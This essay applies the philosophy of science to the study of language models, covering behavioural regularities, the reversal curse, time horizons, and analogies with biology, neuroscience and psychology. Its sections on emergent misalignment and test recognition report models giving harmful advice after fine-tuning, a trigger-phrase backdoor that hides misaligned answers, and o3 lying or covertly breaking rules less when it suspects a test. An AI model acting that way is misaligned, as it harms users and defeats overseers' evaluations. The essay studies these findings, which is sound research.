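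Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, imagine that a company releases the "Newformer", a model that has no attention heads but outperforms every existing transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks. Nobody can afford to train another, and smaller versions behave differently. Most of what researchers had learned about circuits of attention heads would no longer apply. A milder version of this happened with recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Researchers had developed ways to visualise the gates that control memory in these networks, but transformers have no such gates. With the Newformer, researchers could still test on the first day whether it copies names from its prompt, gets stuck repeating phrases or copes with misspellings.

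Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input. If M is the output and B is the rule's prediction, the rule's value is the uncertainty it removes:

H(M) − H(M | B)

If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, H, the uncertainty in bits, is 1. A rule that predicts either answer correctly 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits, so it removes 0.53. A complete copy of the model would predict even better but explain nothing, so Holtzman and colleagues also want the rules to be short.

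Benchmarks measure how well a model does a task but don't describe what it does. A high score for summarising articles doesn't show whether the model copies unfamiliar names from the text. Researchers learned by reading GPT-2's output that it would summarise an article followed by "TL;DR". Holtzman and colleagues doubt that benchmarks could have led to this discovery.

They call language models complex systems because researchers know exactly how each neuron computes its activation but can't easily predict the whole model's behaviour from this. They compare looking for internal structure without a catalogue of behaviours to studying organic chemistry without any biology, which is possible but gives little idea of where to look. Their main example is copying. Researchers noticed that transformers copy from their context, then found heads that do it, which led to the discovery of induction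 heads.

The example shows that behaviour can be a good guide, but not that it must always be studied first. In the modular addition network described earlier, the trigonometric circuit formed over thousands of epochs while the error on unseen pairs stayed high. Someone who watched only the network's answers to those pairs would not have noticed the circuit forming.

The Newformer might also lack the behaviours in the catalogue. Holtzman and colleagues think this is very unlikely as long as developers train models to imitate things people produce. Their view is also a universality hypothesis, but about outputs instead of circuits.

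### Probable answers

To establish a behavioural regularity, researchers start with a pattern they have noticed or derived from what they know about training. They build test items that differ in the supposed cause but match in other respects, and compare the results. They then test models released afterwards, which can't have influenced the hypothesis.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived their hypothesis from the training task. Language models learn to predict text, so they might favour common text even when only one answer is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

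P(input | output) × P(output)

In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A coded message has one correct decoding, so P(output), the general probability of the decoded sentence, should make no difference, but it can matter if the model's estimate of P(input | output) is slightly wrong. Suppose the correct decoding ends with "a bridge of their owl", and the model puts P(input | output) at 0.9 for "owl" and 0.1 for "own". If "own" is 100 times as probable in that sentence, the model will favour "own" by about 11 to 1. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake.

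For the main test, the team took 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They made a third by shuffling the words in the altered sentences. They checked that the coded messages in all three sets were about equally probable as inputs, so the sets differed much only in how probable the answers were. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages with probable answers and 13% of those with the least probable answers.

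The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), tested five models from four companies. The probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect on all five tasks, except that Gemini 1.0 failed to decode any messages and Claude 3 showed no clear effect when forming acronyms. In one of the largest effects, GPT-4's accuracy at swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it ranged from 83% for probable answers to 2% for improbable ones.

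The team also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. It sorted numbers almost equally well into ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which are mentioned about equally often. This makes frequency a much more convincing explanation for the gap in word sorting than the difficulty of sorting backwards.

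OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was a useful new case because it had been trained to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it did much better overall, but it still decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and only 47% of those with the least probable. It did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, perhaps because it did both nearly perfectly. When the team made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", the model again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It formed acronyms from first and second letters almost perfectly, but used far more reasoning tokens for second letters.

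Making a test harder until an effect appears could protect a hypothesis from refutation. But McCoy and colleagues claim only that some answers are harder than others when models make errors, which is still testable. A model that made many errors, equally often on probable and improbable answers, would be evidence against the claim. Researchers can't test it on a model that makes no errors or one that fails every time.

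The evidence that next-token prediction causes the bias is weaker. McCoy and colleagues varied the answers but never the training objective, and they accept that any system trained to model text would probably show a similar bias. Researchers would have to train models with different objectives to find out whether next-token prediction in particular is the cause.

### The reversal curse

Later experiments on the reversal curse did vary the training objective. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." The facts were in three groups of 30, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. In one group the name always came first, and in another the description did. The third group had facts in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such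 statements are reversible.

After training on sentences that put a person's description before their name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name from the description in 96.7% of cases, but the right description from the name in only 0.1%. When the training sentences put the name first, it gave the right description from the name in 50% of cases and the right name from the description in none. For these name-first facts, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one after a description, so its probabilities showed no partial learning of the reversed fact either. The failure persisted with different training settings, a larger dataset and Llama models.

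Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent correctly in 79% of cases, but identified the celebrity from the parent's name in only 33%. This result is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. The 33% figure also covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so the comparison was bound to favour that direction.

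Even in the original experiments, models could reverse a fact that appeared in their prompt, so the curse concerns facts learned through training. Researchers also need to choose facts that can be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, a model that turned "a dog is an animal" into "an animal is a dog" would be making a mistake.

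Researchers soon found that the reversal curse depends on the training objective. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in missing text, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on text in both directions, with names kept intact.

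Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, identified the important difference more precisely. They tested two kinds of training. In masked training, a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In the other method, an ordinary next-token model sees a copy of a sentence with words hidden, then has to produce the full sentence. Both methods helped with facts the models had seen in only one direction. But when the researchers never hid the entity that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to zero:

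| Facts | Masked training | Next-token training with masked copies | Either method, never hiding that entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that seeing the text on both sides isn't enough. During training, the model also has to predict the entity it will later need to name. The differences between the two methods are less informative, because in the last two rows they used different models, BERT-Large and the much larger Gemma 3 4B.

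Ordinary next-token models can sometimes avoid the reversal curse without training on any reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples. The training data included facts such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" and sentences that seem to add no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to nearly 50%. The added sentences require the model to predict "Alice" from a description of Bob, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' condition fairly well.

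The results depended heavily on the wording and the names. When "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the sentence about Alice's husband, the model never learned the reversals. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names but 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

Other exceptions are less clear. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports that fine-tuned models can reverse some facts that belong to a larger structure of knowledge. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that models can learn to suggest possible answers and check them against what they know, but that strict reversals remain difficult.

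The original claim about next-token models was therefore too broad. A narrower claim is that these models rarely reverse an isolated fact if they were never trained to predict the missing name from the other half of the fact. This claim is a better candidate for a law because researchers have changed the supposed cause and seen the behaviour change.

### Misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far more widely than the training examples would suggest. Jan Betley and colleagues described one such change, which they called emergent misalignment, in a 2025 study that *Nature* published in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with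 none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included recommendations to harm people and claims that AI should rule over humans.

The controls helped identify the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. That code was equally flawed, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. It seems to matter that the assistant was harming a user who hadn't asked for insecure code.

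Edward Turner and colleagues found the same effect later in 2025 with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the smallest with half a billion weights. Misaligned answers reached 40% in some models, compared with about 5% for an open Qwen model in Betley and colleagues' experiments. The direction of the effect is thus much more consistent across models and datasets than its size.

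The effect also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict this variation from the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. Some of the variation therefore seems to come from the original model.

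Other researchers looked for the cause inside the models. Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen model during misaligned and aligned answers, and took the average difference as a direction. Removing this direction also greatly reduced misaligned answers in versions of the model fine-tuned on other harmful data. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly affected how often it gave misaligned answers. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted activations in partly the same ways on training and test prompts.

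This is good evidence that different harmful datasets can act through a common internal change. But Soligo and colleagues found the shared direction in fine-tuned versions of one original model, which all started from almost the same weights. Their result doesn't show that Qwen and GPT-4o use the same mechanism, even though the behaviour has recurred across model families. Most of the evidence for a shared direction comes from within a single family.

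### Time horizons: a trend rather than a law

A pattern can be regular for years without being a law. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times people on tasks and then has models attempt them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A simple version of the curve relating success to task length is

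P(success) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is how long the task takes a person and h is the model's horizon. With a horizon of 60 minutes, the model would complete half of the one-hour tasks but 80% of the 15-minute tasks. METR's fitted curves can be steeper or flatter than this one. A long 50% horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failures on much shorter tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024. The horizon would have to double 6.5 times to get from 110 minutes to a month of work, or about 167 hours, which would take nearly four years at the slower rate and about 19 months at the faster one.

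Such a change is possible because the trend relates horizons to release dates, and changing a model's release date doesn't make it more capable. The date stands in for spending, computing power, training methods and much else. If any of these changed at a different rate, the doubling time could change too. Researchers can test a scaling law for loss by setting the number of weights and the amount of data, then checking whether the loss changes as predicted. The trend has no comparable test of invariance, even if a line fits the past data well.

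The measure also depends on the tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that software could score all of METR's tasks automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes humans was generally a good guide to its difficulty for AI. But the relationship bends for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, so progress through that range may look faster or slower than it was.

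METR's current tasks are also inadequate for measuring recent models. In May 2026, METR said it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with them, and in June it described its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Researchers can't tell from such estimates whether the faster trend has continued.

### Several causes for one behaviour

Even a well-tested regularity may not identify a mechanism. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined how their two training methods overcame the reversal curse. In both kinds of model, the representation of a reversed fact was far from that of the original, so the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. The two methods arranged those entries differently. The researchers looked only for linear relationships and compared only 20 facts when measuring distances, so a subtler connection between the entries is possible. But a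 researcher who saw only correct answers might well have assumed that the models had learned one representation of each fact that works in both directions.

The failure may also have several causes. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) treats it as a failure to bind concepts together. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews other explanations for the reversal failures that remain in models able to use text on both sides. One is that names are split into several tokens, which fits Ma and colleagues' results for long names. These causes could act together, and behavioural tests can separate them only if they produce different errors.

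### When models recognise a test

Researchers can no longer safely assume that language models behave the same way whether or not they are being observed. Holtzman and colleagues count this lack of observer effects as an advantage of experimenting on models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported trying to train OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. They couldn't rule out that this accounted for part of the improvement.

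Repeating such a test with more prompts wouldn't solve the problem if the model recognised those as tests too. The results would reliably show how the model behaves in tests, but might not apply to ordinary use. The regularity could also stop holding as newer models become better at recognising tests.

Some behavioural claims are more vulnerable than others to the possibility that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. A model is unlikely to decode "owl" as "own" because it recognised a test, and Berglund and colleagues found the reversal curse in models from 2020. Claims about misbehaviour after fine-tuning are more vulnerable, because a model could answer well in tests and badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues created a simple version of this problem by training a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. The model often gave misaligned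 answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present, but almost never did otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have thought the model was safe.

Research that looks inside the model still needs behavioural evidence. Soligo and colleagues, for example, judged the direction they found by whether removing it reduced misaligned answers. That measurement could also be misleading if the model detected that the questions were a test.

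Behavioural evidence can also correct a mistaken reading of a model's internals. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of language models whose representations of words point in similar directions instead of spreading out evenly. Several research teams treated this as a defect and tried to fix it, but later work suggested it might be harmless or even helpful. Researchers could only settle the question by checking whether the models performed better or worse.

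## How other sciences have handled laws and individual cases

Simon and colleagues compare three ways of studying deep learning to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics, which describes aggregates through scaling laws, would be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, which describes internal parts through circuit studies, would be the biology. The psychology would use behavioural tests to study a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They expect all three to be necessary, with biology connecting the other two.

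They also compare the three sciences with the levels at which the vision scientist David Marr analysed computing systems: what a system computes, which algorithm it uses, and how it physically implements the algorithm. They acknowledge that the match is loose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) assigns matrix multiplications and hardware to the implementation level, about which researchers already know essentially everything. Learning mechanics studies how training arrives at the weights, which none of Marr's levels covers. The three sciences therefore don't form a neat hierarchy, and each comparison needs its own justification.

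### Physics: when individual parts average out

In mechanics, forces move an object through space until it settles where its potential energy is low. Simon and colleagues point out that gradients similarly move a network through the space of possible weights towards low loss. This comparison is helpful, but it doesn't show that we can ignore individual weights as the gas laws let us ignore individual molecules, which Lillicrap and Kording doubt.

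For a gas of N molecules of mass m in a volume V, the pressure p follows from

pV = ⅓ × N × m × (average of v²)

where v is a molecule's speed. If two molecules exchange velocities, the average stays the same, and so does the pressure. Random variation also nearly cancels out. The relative fluctuation in a sum of N similar, independent contributions is roughly 1/√N, which is 10% for 100 molecules but less than one part in 100 billion for the molecules in a litre of air.

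Weights meet these conditions much better before training than after it:

| Condition | Molecules in a gas | Weights before training | Weights after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are very many parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The parts vary almost independently | Mostly | Yes | No, because training coordinates them |
| Shuffling the parts within a layer or container leaves the overall behaviour much the same | Yes | Yes | No |
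| No single part has a large effect | Yes | Yes, in a wide network | Not always, as super weights show |

Physicists can average over parts that differ, provided the differences are random, but in a trained network the differences between weights hold most of what the network has learned. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units, one with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the other with incoming and outgoing weights of 3. For an input of 1, the layer contributes 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. Swapping the two outgoing weights leaves the average weight unchanged but reduces the contribution to 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6.

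Whole neurons are better candidates for averaging, because swapping them along with all their connections doesn't change a layer's output. Simon and colleagues describe a layer, in the limit of infinite width, by the distribution of its neurons' activity, much as a chemist describes a mixture by the proportion of each substance. We can use this description to find how common a type of neuron is without identifying particular neurons. It works less well for a function that depends on one or two unusual neurons.

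The physics comparison has had some practical success. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues trained transformers of different widths and found that, under the standard way of scaling starting weights and updates, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. Under a rule derived from the infinite-width limit, it stayed nearly constant, so researchers could tune it on a narrow model and use it for a wide one. Simon and colleagues say the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths. Later evidence suggests that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width increases. But finding a good learning rate doesn't explain how a network recognises a dog, a question that Simon and colleagues leave largely to interpretability.

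### Biology: generalisations with a history

Biologists study parts whose functions have a history. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology, by explaining where the parts came from. But evolution also gives philosophers a reason to doubt that biology has laws.

In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, Beatty (1995) argues that every generalisation about living things is one of two kinds. Some belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from generalisations in those fields plus starting conditions. The rest are distinctively biological and describe outcomes of evolution that could have been different. Since a law is supposed to be more than a contingent truth, he concludes that there are no laws of biology.

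One of Beatty's examples is the Krebs cycle, a series of eight reactions that most oxygen-using organisms rely on to extract energy from food. The reactions occur by chemistry whenever the right enzymes are present, but so many organisms make those enzymes because of evolution. Some organisms bypass two of the steps. Mendel's first law, that half of an organism's sex cells carry one copy of a gene and half carry the other, also describes an evolved arrangement, and some genes get into more than half of the cells. The Hardy–Weinberg law, a central principle of evolutionary theory, follows from Mendel's, so Beatty counts it as contingent too.

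He distinguishes two kinds of contingency. The weaker kind is that conditions can change, so evolution may later make a common trait rare. The stronger kind is that evolution can produce different results from the same starting point under the same pressures, because mutations are random and organisms can solve the same problem in several ways. For example, a population in a cold climate might evolve larger bodies, which lose heat more slowly, or thicker fur.

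Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky objected that an exception may only show that a law doesn't apply to that organism, and that Mendel's law could be true of a more carefully defined group. Beatty replied that the usual version covers all sexual organisms, and that critics who want a narrower version must specify it. Even a version restricted to the circumstances that favour a trait would face exceptions of the stronger kind.

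Both kinds of contingency apply to neural networks. Developers can change the conditions by adopting a new design, as they did when transformers replaced recurrent networks. The same training recipe can also produce different circuits, depending on the random seed. On Beatty's view, the claim that reordering attention heads leaves a layer's output unchanged is just mathematics, while the claim that language models form previous-token heads describes what current recipes happen to produce.

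Mitchell, in *Pragmatic laws*, replies that this division into laws and everything else hides differences in how contingent generalisations are. Philosophers traditionally require a law to have empirical content, hold everywhere, have no exceptions and be necessary. Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, begins instead with scientists' need for laws to explain, predict and intervene. Generalisations can serve these purposes to different degrees. They vary in the stability of the conditions they depend on, how strongly the cause determines the effect, and how abstractly scientists state them.

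Under Kleiber's law, one of Mitchell's examples, an animal's metabolic rate increases with its body mass to the power ¾. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another should therefore use about 1,000 times as much energy. The law describes products of evolution and would fail Beatty's test, but a biologist can still use it to estimate the energy needs of an animal nobody has measured.

Other philosophers also stop short of calling biology lawless. In *Does Biology Have Laws?*, Brandon (1997) defends a weaker thesis than Beatty's, that biologists explore contingent regularities. In *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, Creath (2023) argues that biology has statistical laws, notably in evolutionary theory, and that it can have them and still be historical. A law about networks could also be statistical, for example by giving the proportion of random seeds that learn a particular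 algorithm.

Mitchell's approach suits artefacts better than a simple verdict on whether they have laws, but it requires researchers to say what a regularity can survive:

| Regularity | Changes it should survive | Changes that could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the heads in a layer leaves its output unchanged | Any change to the data, seed or weights | A design in which the order of heads matters |
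| Ordinary one-layer transformers don't form induction heads | New data and new seeds | A design that gives heads direct access to the preceding token |
| Pythia models form previous-token heads after about 2 billion tokens | New seeds, and sizes in the tested range | Different text, batch sizes or learning rates |
| Head 3 of layer 4 attends to the preceding token | New prompts of the kinds tested | Retraining with another seed |

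Stability matters more in interpretability than in most of biology. Kleiber's law will probably still hold for the mammals alive in a century, but developers can replace a model's design within months, so a regularity that is accurate for today's transformers may not apply to their successors. The regularities most likely to last depend on things developers have little reason to change, such as the repetition in text.

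Simon and colleagues also compare universality with convergent evolution, in which species with similar problems evolve similar solutions. Biologists only count a shared trait as convergent if the species evolved it separately. Human and chimpanzee thumbs don't count, because both species inherited them from a common ancestor. Language models also share ancestors in a sense, because developers reuse designs, code, training text and sometimes weights. Two models may have the same circuit because of this reuse. That would be weaker evidence that the task itself favours the circuit than a match between models built independently.

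### Neuroscience: similar activity from different parameters

Two nervous systems can share a design and produce the same behaviour with very different detailed settings. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this in a model of the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. In this rhythm, three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. The circuit is small and its wiring is well known, so researchers can tell fairly easily whether a version of it works.

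The model had three neurons and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. The team chose five versions of two of the neurons and six versions of the third, then gave each synapse five or six possible strengths. They simulated every combination:

5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The team then applied a stricter standard based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit had to match the animals on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. This standard was met by 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and two circuits with nearly identical activity could differ at least threefold in every setting the team compared.

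Some settings were constrained, however. One synapse was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits and never stronger than 30, although the tested range went up to 100. The same synapse is weak in real lobsters. The speed of the rhythm also depended largely on which version of the pacemaker neuron a circuit had. Studying a single circuit would not have shown which of its settings were essential and which could have been different.

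These were simplified simulations, so they show what could work rather than what animals do. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can adequately show how much real circuits vary. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, addressed the question with experiments on how neurons' own properties and their synapses together produce a target activity. A wide range for one setting is also ambiguous, because other settings may compensate for the variation or the setting may hardly matter.

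The lobster model gives a reason not to look for general laws of artificial networks in the values of individual weights. It suggests looking instead for regularities like the order of the bursts and the limit on one synapse, which held across hundreds of thousands of circuits. Trott notes that neurophysiologists still generalise about types of cell despite this variety, comparing their function, timing, connections and gene expression. Artificial networks have no equivalent of gene expression, which can identify a cell's type independently of what the cell does. Researchers usually have to recognise an attention head by its function, so it is harder to test independently whether heads of that type always have that function.

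### When an average describes no individual

Scientists often deal with variation by averaging. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) shows how this can go wrong. The team built 2,000 model neurons with random conductances, which determine how easily different ions cross the membrane. Of these, 164 fired exactly one spike in each burst. The team then built a new neuron with the average conductances of those 164, and it fired three spikes per burst.

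The one-spike neurons had a low sodium conductance, a low value for one of the potassium conductances, or both. On a graph of the two conductances, they form an L shape, and the average falls in the empty space inside the L. When the team sampled 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, allowing for correlations, only 28% were one-spike neurons. Averaging did work for neurons that fired several spikes per burst.

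The pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) show the same effect. Both have the product 4, while their average, (2.5, 2.5), has the product 6.25. If each pair gives the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU unit, the first two units compute the same function, but the averaged unit's output is 56% larger.

Reordering neurons can make the failure worse. A network can compute the size of a number, ignoring its sign, with two units:

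|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. A second network with the units in the opposite order has incoming weights −1 and 1 and computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' weights gives a network with incoming weights 0 and 0, which outputs zero for every input.

Averaging can still work when networks stay close to a common starting point. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging several fine-tuned versions of one model often improved accuracy. The versions all started from the same weights, so corresponding units probably still had similar roles. With separately trained networks, researchers would first have to match the units and their scales.

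Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several components together in the same animal, because separate averages hide how the components depend on one another. This is difficult with living neurons, but researchers can read all the weights of an artificial network at once, so they have little reason to describe a typical network by its average weights.

### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience

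Complete measurements don't guarantee an explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the right answer.

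"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running video games. The transistors were removed one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain lesions, and removing some of them stopped only one of the games. It would be wrong to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might, because the transistors perform simple operations that any program can use. The switching of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the pixels, although they had no special role in producing it. Other methods detected patterns connected with the chip's clock. The analyses revealed real structure in the data, but they didn't explain the chip as an engineer would, by showing how transistors form logic gates, how gates form registers and adders, and how these carry out instructions.

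Methods that fail on a chip could still work on a brain, because a chip runs on a clock, has little redundancy, and can fail completely if one part breaks. Jonas and Kording accept that the two differ greatly, but they think a method should be able to explain a simple system we understand before we trust it on a complicated one. An artificial network is somewhere between a chip and a brain, since people design its architecture and training sets its weights.

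Another reply is that a tester would learn more from removing a transistor by running single instructions than by starting a whole video game, which involves thousands of them. Experiments can also establish things that removing parts one at a time cannot. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to remember which movement to make. When researchers briefly silenced one side of the relevant brain region, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the movement was due. Comparing the two results showed that either side can maintain the plan and help restore it in the other.

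These replies defend neuroscience's methods against the charge of being useless, but removing transistors still only showed which parts matter, as ablating an attention head does. Hu and colleagues describe a similar history in neuroscience and interpretability. Neuroscientists once hoped to explain vision through cells that respond to particular objects, then turned to the joint activity of many cells. Interpretability researchers later found units in image networks that detect objects, and relearned that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance.

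Bushnaq and colleagues' toy networks were partly a test of this kind for interpretability. Nobody has the equivalent of the chip's circuit diagram for a network trained on ordinary text.

### Psychology: groups and individuals

Psychologists have argued about the particular and the general for nearly a century. Gordon Allport brought Windelband's terms into American psychology in 1937 and urged psychologists to study individuals as well as general laws. In 1942, he wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that one particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because that person will either offend again or not. Paul Meehl and others defended statistical prediction. If all we know about a delinquent is that they come from a broken home, the group's rate is the best basis for a forecast.

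Each side has a point. The group's rate can be a good forecast without explaining why this person offends. It can also be a poor forecast once we know more about them.

Peter Molenaar restated the problem mathematically in 2004. He argued that we can use differences between people to infer how one person varies over time only if the process is ergodic. An ergodic process must be the same for everyone, and its statistical properties must stay constant over time. Many psychological processes fail one or both conditions, because people differ from one another and change as they learn and age.

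Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus tested how well group results describe individuals in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018). They used six sets of repeated measurements, with 87 to 94 participants and an equal number of assessments per person, so that they could compare variation across people with variation across occasions on equal terms. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Someone who relied on the group results could therefore be far too confident about one person.

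Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried replied in 2019 that ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for generalising from groups to individuals. For example, a researcher who wants to generalise only an average needs the group and individual averages to match, but not every other statistic. Molenaar's condition is therefore too strict as a general rule, but researchers still have to check the quantity they care about.

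The same mistake is possible with language models. In this invented example, a researcher sorts two models' answers by length:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are long | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy of short answers | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy of long answers | 50% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 58% | 72% |

The model that writes more long answers is more accurate overall, but within each model the long answers are less accurate. A researcher who compared only the overall scores might wrongly expect either model's longer answers to be its better ones. (Neither comparison shows what would happen if someone made a model write longer answers.)

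Molenaar's conditions also apply differently to models. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so a researcher can test the same model repeatedly without changing it, whereas a person remembers the last test. But separately trained models may not follow the same process, especially when different random seeds produce distinct groups of models.

It is also less clear what the individual is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model from a system that adds a prompt, a way of choosing tokens, and perhaps tools or other models. People talk to the system, so if a chatbot becomes more cautious after its developer rewrites the hidden instructions, its "personality" has changed although its weights haven't. Simon and colleagues' biology and psychology may therefore be about different objects, and a circuit in the model explains the chatbot's behaviour only together with the rest of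 the system.

### What is different about neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because it applies the methods of natural science to objects that are artificial and formal. A physicist looks for mathematics that fits what happens in the world. An interpretability researcher starts with a complete mathematical description of the network and does experiments to understand it. Several differences from the older sciences follow:

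| Difference | Borrowed aim it strengthens | Borrowed aim it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read every weight and activation | Studying how all the parts of one individual vary together | Describing an unmeasurable individual by a group average |
| Researchers can repeat training | Measuring which outcomes depend on chance | Treating one outcome as a historical event that can't recur |
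| Interventions on weights and activations are exact | Testing hypotheses about causes inside one individual | Relying on accidental damage or correlations |
| Networks are artificial | Changing a design to find the limits of a law | Compiling a permanent catalogue of parts |
| Networks are formal objects | Deriving regularities from known rules | Expecting understanding to follow from a complete description of the parts |

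Repeatable training changes Beatty's argument the most. He takes up Stephen Jay Gould's suggestion that evolution would end differently if someone could replay it. Nobody can replay the history of life, but researchers have repeated the training of small Pythia models ten times at each size. They can keep the data and design fixed to measure the stronger kind of contingency, then change them to study the weaker kind. Researchers can therefore test whether a network could have turned out differently, and they can often express the answer as a frequency.

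These advantages depend on access to the weights and on money for repeated training, so the case for seeking statistical laws across seeds is strongest for small models. With a model trained only once, researchers are more like historians, although they can examine their subject far more thoroughly.

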